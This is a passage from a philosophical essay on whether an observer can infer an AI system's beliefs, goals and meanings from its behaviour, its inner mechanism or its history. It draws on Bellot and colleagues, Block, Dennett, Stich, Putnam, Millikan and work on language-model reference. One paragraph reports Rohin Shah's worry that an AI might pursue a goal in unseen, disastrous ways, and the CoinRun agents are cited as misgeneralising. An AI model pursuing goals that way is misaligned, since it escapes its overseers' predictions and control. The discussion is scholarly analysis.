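Armstrong and Mindermann admit that in practice we could also watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards, though we would still be relying on our usual assumptions about people. The program also helps only if its variable for the chance of winning represents that chance. If an observer may swap the labels for winning and losing, a program that calls when it expects to win can be read as one that calls when it expects to lose, much as swapping true and false turns an AND gate into an OR gate.

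### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can infer about a system's beliefs when its goal is known. They make three main assumptions. The first is that the system acts as if it had a causal model of its surroundings, whatever its inner workings. The second is that it chooses whatever that model predicts will give the best average result, on a measure the observer can see. The third, which they call grounding, is that the model is correct about the effects of each choice in the environment where the observer has watched the system.

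In their example, an AI system chooses between treatment 0 (T0) and treatment 1 (T1) for patients whose blood pressure is at level 0 or level 1. There are five equally common types of patient, which the observer can't tell apart. The developers want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The table shows two models that the system might have, with good outcomes marked 1 and bad outcomes marked 0.

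| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usual outcome, T0 / T1 | Pressure fixed, model A, T0 / T1 | Pressure fixed, model B, T0 / T1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

Both models match everything the observer has seen. Without the second drug, both predict good outcomes for 40% of patients on treatment 0 and 60% on treatment 1, so the system would choose treatment 1 in either case. The models also make the same predictions for patients of types 1 and 4 who take the second drug, because their blood pressure was already at level 1. Their predictions differ for types 2, 3 and 5, because nobody has seen these patients with blood pressure at that level. With blood pressure fixed, model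 A predicts an average result of 0.8 from treatment 1 and 0.2 from treatment 0, while model B predicts 0.4 from treatment 1 and 0.8 from treatment 0. The system will therefore keep choosing treatment 1 if it has model A and switch to treatment 0 if it has model B, and the observer cannot tell from its past behaviour which it will do.

### What behaviour can still rule out

The paper's main theorem gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a choice. The data show how each treatment works for patients whose blood pressure is already at the new level. For everyone else, the system's model could predict anything. The observer therefore compares one treatment's worst possible result, in which it fails for everyone else, with the other's best possible result, in which it works for everyone else. If the worst result is still better, the system won't choose the other treatment.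 If neither treatment passes this test, there are always two models that fit the data and recommend different treatments.

Behaviour is a better guide to what a system will do after a change in conditions if the new conditions were already common before the change. In the example, 40% of patients already have blood pressure at level 1. Treatment 1 works for all of them, so its average result after the change could be anything from 0.4 to 1. Treatment 0 works for half of them, so its result could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either choice. Suppose instead that 90% of patients already had blood pressure at level 1, and that those who did well on treatment 1 made up 80% of all patients, while those who did well on treatment 0 made up 20%. The ranges would then be 0.8 to 0.9 for treatment 1 and 0.2 to 0.3 for treatment 0, and the observer could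 be sure that the system would not choose treatment 0.

Watching the system in several environments can narrow the ranges further. But if the system learns that something affecting blood pressure has changed, but not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that a system believes its decisions are unfair, in the sense that a patient would have had a different outcome if he had belonged to another race or gender. This is because any behaviour is compatible with the belief that a different race or gender would have made no difference.

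The assumptions are demanding, but Bellot and colleagues show that observers can relax them if they accept weaker conclusions. If the system's probabilities may differ slightly from the real ones, the ranges become somewhat wider. If the system may be pursuing something other than the measured outcome, and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, past behaviour again rules out nothing, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised about goals.

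The two results differ in whether more behaviour could settle the question. The developers could find out whether the system has model A or model B by giving it a patient who takes the second drug and seeing which treatment it chooses, but no choice by the mouse could show that it doesn't hate cheese. A trial on a real patient might be a bad way to get the missing medical evidence. Looking inside the system may be safer, and Bellot and colleagues show that even partial knowledge of the causal structure can narrow the ranges.

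### A machine that looks up its replies

Models A and B would lead to different behaviour in some situations. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block describes a machine that could pass for a person in every possible conversation of a given length, but argues that it has no intelligence.

Block's machine is a response to the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which. A judge can type only so much in an hour, so an hour-long test has a finite number of possible conversations. Block imagines programmers who write a sensible reply to every possible opening message, even a string of random letters, then to every possible response to that reply, and so on until the hour is up. They base the replies on Block's Aunt Bubbles, so if the judge asks for an explanation of general relativity,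 the machine tells him to ask her nephew, the professor. At each step, the machine finds the conversation so far in its memory and prints the next line. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a jukebox", even though it does as well in the test as Aunt Bubbles would.

Block uses the machine to attack the view that two systems can't differ mentally unless they differ in how they behave or would behave. Davidson and others held this view while rejecting the idea that mental states are just dispositions to behave. If Aunt Bubbles is intelligent and the machine isn't, then behaviour alone doesn't settle whether a system is intelligent, and the answer also depends on how the system produces its replies.

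An obvious objection is that the machine couldn't exist. A keyboard with 50 keys can produce about 10¹⁷⁰ different messages of 100 characters, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block accepts this but replies that Turing's test was meant to capture the concept of intelligence, and a definition has to work in imaginary cases too. This is a good reply to someone who defines intelligence by behaviour, but it is less effective against someone who only treats behaviour as evidence of intelligence. Since no real machine could store all the replies, anything that can converse sensibly for an hour about whatever the judge chooses must be doing more than looking them up.

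Simpler tricks can work in easier tests. In a 1991 contest, five of ten judges mistook a version of ELIZA for a human. ELIZA is a short program that picks out key words and returns stock replies. A question ending in "aren't you?" was enough to confuse it, so judges can expose ELIZA by asking better questions, which would not work on the Aunt Bubbles machine within the hour.

A longer test would expose a machine that relies on stored replies, since the replies would run out, whereas a person could go on. Block answers that people also stop eventually, when they give up or die. To say that a person could go on forever, we have to imagine her with unlimited memory and motivation, which means distinguishing her ability to think from both. Someone who defines the mind by behaviour alone can't draw that distinction.

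Interpretationists can also accept that the machine has beliefs. Dennett used his example of two black boxes to argue that a pattern can be real even if nobody can describe it briefly in physical terms. The machine's replies follow such a pattern, because someone who knew Aunt Bubbles well could often predict them. But the pattern would break down if someone altered the machine. If an engineer edited one stored line to make the nephew a plumber, only that conversation would change. If Aunt Bubbles came to believe that her nephew was a plumber, her replies would change in every conversation where his job mattered. The Othello network is closer to Aunt Bubbles, since changing its record of one disc affected which moves it treated as legal.

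Block points out that the machine's programmers thought of every clever remark in advance. A judge who took the replies as a sign of intelligence would therefore have been right that somebody intelligent was responsible for them, but wrong about who. Block objects to how the machine processes information, not to its history, and so would presumably still deny that it was intelligent if an identical memory had come about by accident. Block doesn't require a machine to think as people do, only that its way of working itself be intelligent.

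Block's example gives a strong reason to think that mechanism matters to whether an attribution is true, but only if we agree with him that the machine isn't intelligent. It doesn't show that we need to look inside a system that could actually exist before we have good reason to think it intelligent.

### Whether there is a further fact

If two descriptions both fit everything a system does or would do, perhaps there is nothing more to know about which is correct. This is clearly true in some cases. For example, doubling every number in a reward function, so that a mouse values cheese at 0.8 instead of 0.4, doesn't change which actions are best or which outcomes the mouse prefers.

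Interpretationists extend this answer to more interesting cases. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, discusses Dennett's example of two robots that imitate a woman called Mary. Ruth runs the same program as Mary, while Sally produces the same actions by a different method, with small differences in such things as delays and errors. Dennett holds that attributing Mary's beliefs and desires to either robot predicts its actions equally well. If having beliefs and desires is only a matter of being predictable in this way, nobody has to decide whether Sally "really" shares Mary's beliefs. jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, defends the same view of AI systems. On this account, how well the intentional stance predicts a system for a given observer is an objective matter, and asking whether the system is also really an agent is a confusion.

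This doesn't mean that the mouse is as likely to hate cheese as to love it. An interpretationist can say that wanting something partly means usually doing what gets it. The assumption that favours love over hate is then part of the concept of wanting, and the claim that the mouse hates cheese is false. This seems the best answer to Armstrong and Mindermann's more extreme examples.

Behaviour is a weaker guide when two descriptions of someone's desires are both plausible. Stich describes Smith, who knows that chocolate will give him a week of painful hives but buys a bar and eats it anyway. Perhaps he wanted the chocolate more than he wanted to avoid the hives, or perhaps he wanted to avoid the hives more and failed to act on it. Both descriptions could fit everything he would ever do, yet a friend who wanted to help him would have to choose between handing him the bar and hiding it. An interpretationist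 may reply that this choice depends on what is good for Smith, which his desires don't settle. Someone who thinks of desires as inner states would expect his brain to contain at least part of the answer about which he wanted more.

### Irrational people and Martian puppets

Smith also illustrates Stich's main criticism of Dennett. The intentional stance assumes that a system believes and wants what it ought to, but people often don't. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives a customer two cents too little change, she assumes that he is bad at sums, not that he is a cheat or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents. Stich argues that a theory of perfectly rational believers cannot describe such an ordinary mistake.

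Stich considers two ways for Dennett to respond. One is to say that descriptions in terms of belief don't apply when people are irrational, so we have to explain their behaviour in terms of design or physics. This is plausible for some cases of insanity but not for a mistake in arithmetic. The other is to allow for imperfect reasoners, each with particular weaknesses. Stich thinks this is better, but Dennett had doubts, and compared allowing some level of error in a theory of belief to adding a rule to chess that permits a certain number of illegal moves.

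Stich also doubts that anyone knows what a creature "ought" to believe. When a fly passes, it is unclear whether a frog ought to believe that there is a fly, that there is food, or that flicking its tongue will bring something tasty. Natural selection doesn't settle this, because it favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that becomes ill after one meal may do well to avoid all similar food, even if most of it is harmless.

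Stich proposes that we attribute beliefs by comparing others with ourselves instead of with an ideal. On his account, when we say that someone believes something, we mean that she is in an inner state similar to the one that would lead us to say it sincerely. This explains why we readily accept only the mistakes we can imagine making ourselves. If an engineer overlooks a danger because seeing it required a theorem that nobody had yet proved, we understand. But suppose a worker has memorised the instruction to evacuate when a red light flashes. If he sees the light and says that evacuating never occurred to him, we look for a hidden motive.

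This is a plausible account of where many of our normative assumptions come from. It also suggests that these assumptions will be least reliable for systems that reason very differently from us, including some AI systems. Stich accepts that we would have no comfortable way to say what such a system believes.

Another criticism concerns whether beliefs are inner states. Dennett conceded that we would have to revise our view of some "people" if we discovered that they were puppets controlled by Martians. Stich replies that the puppets would be just as predictable as before. If the discovery would still make us deny that they have beliefs, then our ordinary concept of belief requires more than successful prediction. Dennett could answer that the beliefs are real but belong to the Martians, just as the intelligence behind the Aunt Bubbles machine belongs to its programmers. But we can't reach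 that conclusion just by watching the puppets, because we would also have to find out what controls them.

### Predicting behaviour nobody has seen

Even someone who cares only about prediction may need more than a record of past success. In a comment on jbkjr's essay, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah agreed with most of it but thought it understated a problem. Many people worry that an AI system will pursue a goal in the real world in ways it never did during testing, with disastrous results. The intentional stance may have predicted the system well so far, but never in a situation that involved human extinction. Its past success doesn't explain why it should also work for such a different prediction. Shah thought the reason to expect this would have to come from elsewhere, such as how the system works inside, trends across AI systems, or the kinds of behaviour that training tends to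 favour.

The essay's author replied that we can also require an attribution to predict behaviour in new situations. Finding one that does requires assumptions about the system's inner workings and training. These explain why the attribution keeps working, but in the author's view, what makes the system an agent is still that the attribution predicts its behaviour. Shah agreed.

For example, anyone who knew that the coin had always been in the same place during the CoinRun agents' training had reason to doubt that the agents would seek it elsewhere.

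## Surroundings and history as evidence of what a state is about

The CoinRun agents' history was evidence about what they would do next. Many philosophers think a system's history and surroundings also help determine what its states are about. If they are right, two systems with identical mechanisms can have different beliefs, and studying the mechanisms alone will not reveal the difference.

### A coin detector in Panama

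In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett describes a device in an American soft-drink machine that accepts quarters and rejects other objects. Inserting a quarter puts the device into a state called Q, which we could loosely translate as "this is a US quarter". But the device rejects some real quarters, and certain metal slugs also put it into Q. Engineers could make it more accurate, but no version would be foolproof, and improving it isn't worth the cost while slugs are rare.

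Suppose someone ships the device to Panama and installs it in a drinks machine that takes quarter-balboas, which have the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal as US quarters. Its mechanism hasn't changed, and the same objects still put it into Q. But accepting a quarter-balboa is now correct, and accepting a US quarter is a mistake.

A complete record of the coin detector's inner states wouldn't show a technician which coins it had misidentified. The laws of physics don't help, because the device obeys them whether it is right or wrong. Dennett concludes that only the shared intentions of its designers, owners and users make it a quarter detector rather than a detector of both quarters and slugs.

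This is easy to accept for a machine built for a purpose. Dennett makes the more controversial claim that the same is true of people, with natural selection in place of the designers. Natural selection left no written specification, so several accounts of what some part of us is for may fit equally well. Dennett holds that in that case there is no fact about which account is right or what that part's states mean.

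In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett rejects vending machines as examples of belief and desire because they don't do things to get what they want. When the coin detector accepts a coin, it doesn't do so because it "thinks" this will bring it a quarter. That is a good reason to deny that state Q is a belief, but Q could still be about quarters, since having a content is different from having an attitude to it.

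### A thermostat with more links to the world

A thermostat comes closer to having a goal. We might say that it wants the room to be warmer and believes that turning on the boiler will achieve this. Its inner organisation, however, supports only something like "A is too F, so do K". As Dennett points out in *True Believers*, the same control mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different parts. The thermostat's states are about this particular boiler because this is the one it controls.

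Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. It gets an eye for recognising shivering people and an ear for hearing people say how cold they are. It learns enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is probably cold in December. It also chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes its inner structure more complicated and leaves fewer other jobs it could do. Eventually there is only one practical way to interpret its states, although Dennett says that others always remain possible in principle. Unlike the coin detector, it would also notice if its surroundings changed.

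The mechanism is therefore better evidence of what a system's states are about when the system is complicated than when it is simple. An engineer who found the improved thermostat in a warehouse could infer a lot about where it had come from, but she couldn't tell which boiler its states had been about, because an identical device could have controlled an identical boiler in another building. The computer scientist Philip Agre makes a similar point about thermometers. A thermometer indicates the temperature "here", which is room 11 until someone carries the thermometer to room 23.

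Sometimes nobody can recover the relevant history. In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett describes Tom, who has carried the same lucky penny for years, throws it into a fountain full of identical pennies, and later picks one out. That penny either is or isn't his lucky penny, even if nobody will ever know which. If Tom keeps thinking about his lucky penny, its history also seems to determine which penny he is thinking about.

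Bennett thinks attributing beliefs to a simple thermostat is instructive but false, because a single mechanism explains everything it does. We can say that its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, without saying that it tries to keep the room near 68. Bennett proposes a "unity condition": a system has beliefs and goals only if they unite a range of its behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal that runs, climbs, digs or keeps still to get food, in response to many different sights, smells and sounds, probably meets this condition. A chameleon that catches flies would not meet it if one simple link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement explained every catch.

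Davidson objected that, on this view, an animal could lose its beliefs because scientists had discovered how it worked. Bennett replied that the attribution of beliefs depends on whether a single mechanism explains the animal's behaviour, not on whether anyone knows about it. Discovering such a mechanism would show that the attribution had always been wrong. The variety of an animal's behaviour can also give us good reason to think that no single mechanism explains it, even if we know little about its nervous system.

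The condition also makes an animal's surroundings important as evidence. Suppose a monkey gives a certain cry when it sees a leopard, and the other monkeys climb trees. The monkey may only want them to climb, or it may want them to believe that a leopard is nearby. Bennett suggests checking whether it sometimes gives the cry when it can see that every monkey within earshot is already in a tree. If it does, a desire to make them climb can't explain all the cries. A researcher who had only a recording of the cry, or even of the monkey's brain, might not know where the other monkeys were.

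Bennett's objection is strongest against the simple thermostat. The improved thermostat responds to many kinds of evidence in many ways, so it would probably meet the unity condition. So Bennett and Dennett disagree about where belief begins, but they would look for similar evidence of it.

### Understanding a car

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that you don't understand a car if you know only how it works inside. You also need to know that cars carry people along roads, that drivers press the accelerator to make the car go, and that they move the gearshift to go backwards. In another of Harman's examples, a program has three possible inputs. Input A leads to output X, C leads to Y, and B has no effect. Few people could guess from this description, though it is complete, that the program controls an air-conditioner.

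Harman accepts that engineers can test a car in a laboratory, or a radio receiver when nobody is broadcasting. But he thinks they understand what they are testing only because they have roads or broadcasts in mind. In the same way, we understand a brain in a vat by imagining it as part of a person in a suitable environment.

Harman thinks a functionalist account of a mental state's causal role must include things in the animal's surroundings. On his view, an animal has thoughts about food only if perceiving food can, under certain conditions, lead it to eat the food. If the role's inputs were only patterns of light on the retina and its outputs only muscle contractions, a physiologist could describe the whole role without mentioning anything outside the body. On Harman's version of functionalism, evidence about a state's role includes evidence about the things the animal perceives and acts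 on.

Harman is surely right that we need to know about roads to understand what a car is for, but it doesn't immediately follow that the surroundings help determine what state the car is in. An engine can run at 3,000 revolutions a minute on a test stand as well as on a road. Harman also has to say which surroundings are relevant, since some cars are only ever kept in museums. A natural answer is the surroundings people built the car for, but that makes the car's history part of the evidence too.

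### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam's 1975 thought experiment is the best-known argument that content depends on surroundings. Putnam imagines a distant planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth. Its lakes and rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but is made of a different chemical, XYZ. Its inhabitants call this liquid "water". Before either planet has discovered chemistry, a person on Earth and her double on Twin Earth have matching brain states and would say the same things about "water", but her word refers to H₂O and her double's refers to XYZ.

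The two women's beliefs can't explain this difference, because neither knows anything about chemical composition. The word also doesn't seem to have changed its meaning when chemists identified H₂O, since they discovered what water had been all along. Putnam concluded that a word's reference depends partly on the speaker's surroundings. It can also depend on other people. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he still meant elms by "elm", because he used the word for whatever tree experts called by that name.

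Externalists extend this conclusion from words to beliefs. When the woman on Earth thinks that there is water in the ocean, her belief is about H₂O, while the matching belief on Twin Earth is about XYZ. A chemist could detect this difference by testing water from the nearest lake, but even a perfect scan of each woman's brain would not show it.

Dennett doubts that surroundings always determine what a state is about. He imagines a tribe that has a word, "glug", for an explosive gas in its marshes. All the gas its members have encountered so far is methane. When a visitor shows them acetylene, they call it "glug" too. This is a mistake if "glug" means methane, but not if it means any gaseous hydrocarbon. Both are natural kinds and both fit the tribe's past use of the word, so neither chemistry nor past use determines which meaning is correct. Dennett thinks there may be no fact about what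 they meant. This seems plausible for "glug", but it doesn't undermine Putnam's main example. Even if it is unclear exactly what the woman on Earth means by "water", there is little reason to think it includes a liquid that nobody on Earth has ever encountered.

### Looking for content inside the head

Externalism makes it harder to read beliefs from a mechanism. Chalmers considers three ways researchers who study AI systems could respond. They could include facts about the environment in their data, although it is hard to know in advance which facts they will need, and some may be unknown. They could look only for narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the system. Or they could use environmental facts when they have them and fairly narrow descriptions when they don't. For example, they could replace "water" with "the clear liquid around here", which describes what the woman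 on each planet believes is in the ocean.

Chalmers thinks that all mental states have both narrow content and wide content, which depends on the environment, and that narrow content is enough for many purposes. For example, it is enough to predict that either woman will go to the lake when she is thirsty. Harman objects to the idea that only what the two women share can explain their behaviour. If Charles pushes Bob out of a boat and Bob drowns, Charles's push caused his death, even though Bob would also have drowned if someone else had pushed him. This is a fair reply to the claim that wide content explains nothing, but it doesn't show that narrow content is useless, because we can predict that Bob will drown without knowing who pushed him.

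A more serious difficulty is that a system may have very little narrow content. The simple thermostat's would be little more than "A is too F", because its mechanism would work just as well in a water tank. Narrow content becomes more informative as a system's inner organisation rules out more interpretations. A person's may be specific enough to show that she wants a clear, drinkable liquid. But the narrow content of a small network that an engineer could connect to several different machines may not give a researcher any of the information she wanted.

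Egan (1999), by contrast, argues in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* that psychology should identify mental processes by what happens inside the head, but that the contents it assigns to them should usually depend on the environment. These claims are compatible because, as in her later account of content as a gloss, a computational state could have different content and still be the same state.

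Egan adapts an example from Martin Davies in which part of one creature's visual system computes depth by comparing the images from its two eyes. A physically identical part of another creature's auditory system computes some property of sounds. If a surgeon swapped the two parts, neither creature would behave differently. Egan concludes that they are the same mechanism and compute the same mathematical function. One represents depth and the other represents sound only because of where they are. Egan thinks several senses probably use the same calculation to smooth their signals, so real brains may contain something similar.

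Critics reply that, if this is so, the states in a theory of vision aren't essentially visual, which they regard as absurd. Egan accepts this consequence. A scientist who wants to know how an animal sees has to interpret some of its inner states as representing depth, because that interpretation connects the calculation to seeing. If the same states also happened to vary with the stock market, nobody would conclude that the animal was following share prices, because the scientist set out to explain vision and the market has no causal connection with the animal's eyes.

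Egan argues for identifying mechanisms narrowly mainly because doing so makes theories more general. A theory that ignores the difference between H₂O and XYZ applies to people on both planets, and it can predict how a visual system would work in surroundings where it no longer represented anything we could name. This is a good reason to describe mechanisms without mentioning their contents, but not to think that we can work out the contents from the mechanism alone. Egan is closer to Putnam than to Chalmers on that question, because she expects the two women to share a psychology but to have beliefs about different liquids.

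### The frog and the fly

Frogs snap at flies, but they also snap at small pellets moved past them. A state in the frog's visual system responds to both and triggers the snap. Stich considered "fly" and "food" as possible meanings of this state, but it might just mean that a small dark thing is moving. Snapping at a pellet is a mistake if the state means "fly", but not if it means "small dark thing moving".

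| What triggers the state | If it means "fly" | If it means "food" | If it means "small dark moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | correct | correct | correct |
| Another edible insect | mistaken | correct | correct |
| A pellet | mistaken | mistaken | correct |
| A nerve that fires with nothing there | mistaken | mistaken | mistaken |

If the frog's state is about whatever it correlates with best, it is about small dark moving things, and the frog isn't mistaken about the pellet. Teleosemantics holds instead that what a state is about depends on what it is supposed to do, which depends on what selection, design or training shaped it for. A heart is supposed to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals with hearts survive, and it still has that function when it is diseased and pumps badly. Similarly, a state can be supposed to indicate something even when it fails to.

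Ruth Millikan looks at the parts of the frog that use the state. When the state triggers a snap, the tongue brings something in and the stomach digests it. In the past, this helped frogs survive only when what they caught was nutritious. It didn't matter to the stomach whether the catch was dark, or whether it was a fly or some other edible insect. Millikan therefore concludes that the state means something like "frog food", and that the frog is wrong about the pellet. On this view, a signal can even be wrong most of the time. Beavers slap the water with their tails to warn of danger. The slap means danger even if most alarms are false, because the times when the danger was real explain why beavers evolved to respond to it.

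Karen Neander looks at the parts that produce the state. Frogs' visual systems evolved to respond to small, dark, moving things because responding to them got earlier frogs food. Neuroscientists also cite these features when explaining how frogs recognise prey. She therefore concludes that the state represents something small, dark and moving. On her account, the frog's visual system represents the pellet correctly, although snapping at it does the frog no good. It would misrepresent something large if nerve damage made it respond to it as it does to small things.

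Jerry Fodor objected that evolutionary history can't settle whether a frog's state is about food or about small dark moving things. Where frogs evolved, nearly all the small dark moving things were food, so a frog that detected one nearly always detected the other. Evolution would have had the same result whichever description we use. Dennett accepts this and concludes, as he does for the coin detector in a doubtful case, that there is no further fact about which description is correct. Millikan and Neander can reply that evolution depends on causes. Frogs survived because what they caught was nutritious, and they caught it because it was dark and moving. But these are different parts of one causal history, and the history alone doesn't determine which part gives the state its content.

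We would have more reason to think that some of the frog's states were about food if it could learn by taste to ignore pellets while still snapping at flies, or if it also searched for food by smell. Dennett made the thermostat's states more specific in the same way. If the frog can do neither, Neander's answer seems better for predicting its behaviour, while Millikan's better explains why frogs have such a state.

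### A man with no past

If the content of a system's states depends on its history, a system with no history has no states with content. Davidson tested this idea in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987) with the story of Swampman. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp, destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby, and by coincidence turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy greets Davidson's friends, moves into his house and seems to write philosophy, and nobody can tell it from the original.

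Davidson concluded that Swampman has no thoughts and means nothing by what it says. It can't recognise Davidson's friends, because it has never met them, or mean by "house" what Davidson meant, because it never learned the word. Teleosemantics has a similar consequence, since evolution and learning didn't select any of Swampman's states for anything. Many philosophers find this incredible and take it as a reason to reject the theory. An interpretationist who follows Dennett's *True Believers* would say that Swampman has beliefs from the moment it stands up, because treating it as a believer predicts its behaviour so well.

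Millikan accepts that Swampman would have no beliefs. Neander compares Swampman to a cow that came about in the same way. A biologist who classifies animals by their ancestry wouldn't count it as a cow, however much it looked like one, so our first reaction that Swampman has beliefs may not be reliable. David Papineau treats teleosemantics as a discovery about what beliefs are in the actual world. On his view, imagining Swampman doesn't refute it, just as imagining a similar liquid made of something else doesn't refute the discovery that water is H₂O. Other supporters of the theory drop the requirement of a past and say that a state's function depends on what it now contributes to the system's survival. Swampman would then soon have beliefs, but history would no longer be part of the evidence for what they are about.

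Egan's view allows a compromise. She imagines a visual system that appears by random mutation in a strange environment, and says it would still compute the same function even if we couldn't say what it represented. Similarly, we could say that Swampman has the same psychology as Davidson and leave open what its states are about. After a few weeks in Davidson's house, it would have its own history, and most of these philosophers could agree that it had thoughts about the house.

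I think the Swampman story is a bigger problem for teleosemantics as an account of what makes an attribution true than as advice about evidence. Swampman's behaviour would mislead us about his history, but coincidences on that scale don't happen. When a real system behaves as if it recognises a friend, it has nearly always learned to do so from the friend or from information about her, so its behaviour is good evidence of its history.

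### Whether a language model's words refer

Language models have a history, mostly with text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that text alone isn't enough to learn what words mean. In their example, two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and replies in their place. It has never seen a coconut and doesn't know what the signals stand for. Bender and Koller thought it would fail when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Language models now give plausible answers to such questions. But Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, note that the octopus's messages would seem meaningless to many people even if nobody detected the deception.

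Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that the octopus argument leaves out where text comes from. In their example, ants happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student called Luke sends the same sentence in a text message. Gödel proved this, not Peano, and Luke has read nothing else about Peano. Yet Luke has made a false statement about Peano, while the ants have made no statement. Luke's word refers to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. His only substantial belief about Peano can't explain the connection, since it is false and fits Gödel better.

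If a language model learned the name from the same sentence, its word might refer to Peano for the same reason. Mandelkern and Linzen appeal to the history of the words in the training text and to the model's membership in a community of speakers. They consider it an open question whether models belong to such a community. Models converse in fairly ordinary ways, which is some evidence that they do, but referring may require an intention to use a word as the community does. Mandelkern and Linzen think this intention would have to be slight and implicit, because young children can refer to things without reflecting on language, and that it is unclear whether models have it.

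*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) presses this objection, pointing out that externalism doesn't imply Mandelkern and Linzen's view of models. In Saul Kripke's influential account of how names pass from one speaker to another, a person who learns a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. If that is right, a complete history of the training text wouldn't show that a model's words refer, because we would also need evidence of that intention, which is a propositional attitude. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) makes the milder criticism that inherited histories explain how a model's words connect to earlier human uses, but not everything about how they refer.

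### What developers trained a model to do

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, apply externalism to an imaginary network called SmartCredit. SmartCredit gives Lucie a score of 550, which is too low for the mortgage she has requested from her bank. She wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network's ten layers of 128 neurones, its roughly 150,000 connections and every step of the calculation, but none of this answers her question. The network's training is more informative, because developers adjusted the network until its outputs matched the scores that human assessors had given in millions of old cases. With other training data, the same initial network could have learned to predict people's politics or their favourite films.

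Cappelen and Dever conclude that the details of the computation are mostly the wrong place to look for what an AI system's states and outputs are about. They compare looking there to examining the threads of a dollar bill to find out why it is valuable. They accept that inner states may play some part. For simpler programs, the computation can be enough to show what an output is about. If a program divides 5009 by every smaller whole number above 1, finds that none divides it exactly and prints "5009 is a prime number", the code explains why the output is about being prime.

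Cappelen and Dever think externalism needs changes before it can apply to AI, because philosophers developed it for humans. Kripke's account, for example, describes people passing on names in conversation. Cappelen and Dever want to keep the general pattern, in which content depends on history and social use, and drop the details peculiar to humans. They suggest that the right version is the one that lets interpreters learn the most from a system's outputs. They therefore appeal to facts about how people use a system as well as how developers trained it.

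Coelho Mollo and Millière rely more on teleosemantics. They hold that a state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing, and if evolution, learning or training kept the state because carrying this information was useful. The first condition allows indirect links. Most people know about enriched uranium only from others, but they can still think about it. Text written by people who have dealt with the world gives a model the same kind of link.

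To meet the second condition, they appeal mainly to fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further by rewarding helpful and accurate answers. Accuracy depends on the world, so if training keeps a state because it helps the model answer accurately, that state has the function of carrying information about the world. They think learning to predict text may sometimes be enough by itself, as when the Othello network came to track the discs because this helped it predict legal moves. They are less confident about this argument and limit it to narrow subjects.

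When researchers gave GPT-3 a few colour words with their numerical colour codes, it produced good codes for other colour words, so its representations probably had a similar structure to the colours. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think this is enough to show that the representations refer to colours, because it is too easy to find some mapping between two structures. Rich sensory data isn't enough either, and a model doesn't need a camera or a body. They imagine a model that learns to predict recordings of everything people see, hear and do over a lifetime. Its data would be far richer than a language model's, but it too would only be predicting the next part of a recording.

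The appeal to fine-tuning raises the frog's problem again. People often judge a model's answers and reward the ones that seem accurate to them. Training might therefore keep a state because it tracks the truth, or because it tracks what the judges believe. The two usually coincide, as food and small dark moving things did for the frog's ancestors. SmartCredit's 550 could likewise mean that Lucie is a bad risk, or that an old-fashioned assessor would have judged her to be one. The training records could help decide between these readings if they included enough cases in which the judges were wrong and developers later corrected the score.

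Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that a direct connection between representations and things in the world is what matters, but argues that Coelho Mollo and Millière haven't solved the problem. In a comment on their summary of the paper, Wojciech Kryszak asks why their conditions wouldn't also cover a simple feedback controller, given that engineers choose its settings because they work. Perhaps they would, and Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that a controller's state is about the temperature, because they say that a state can have content without the system having a mind. Bennett's objection would still count against saying that the controller believes anything.

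In the summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière also say that a model's states might have contents that match no human concept. Training leads a model to track whatever helps it predict or earn rewards, and those things may not fit human categories. Researchers could then know a model's whole history and still lack the words to say what one of its states was about.

### Names that nobody has used before

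In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald present a test for all these accounts. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person, and describe them under it. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, played an important part in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre. But nobody had used it for Robespierre in the training text, so the name can't have inherited its reference from that text.

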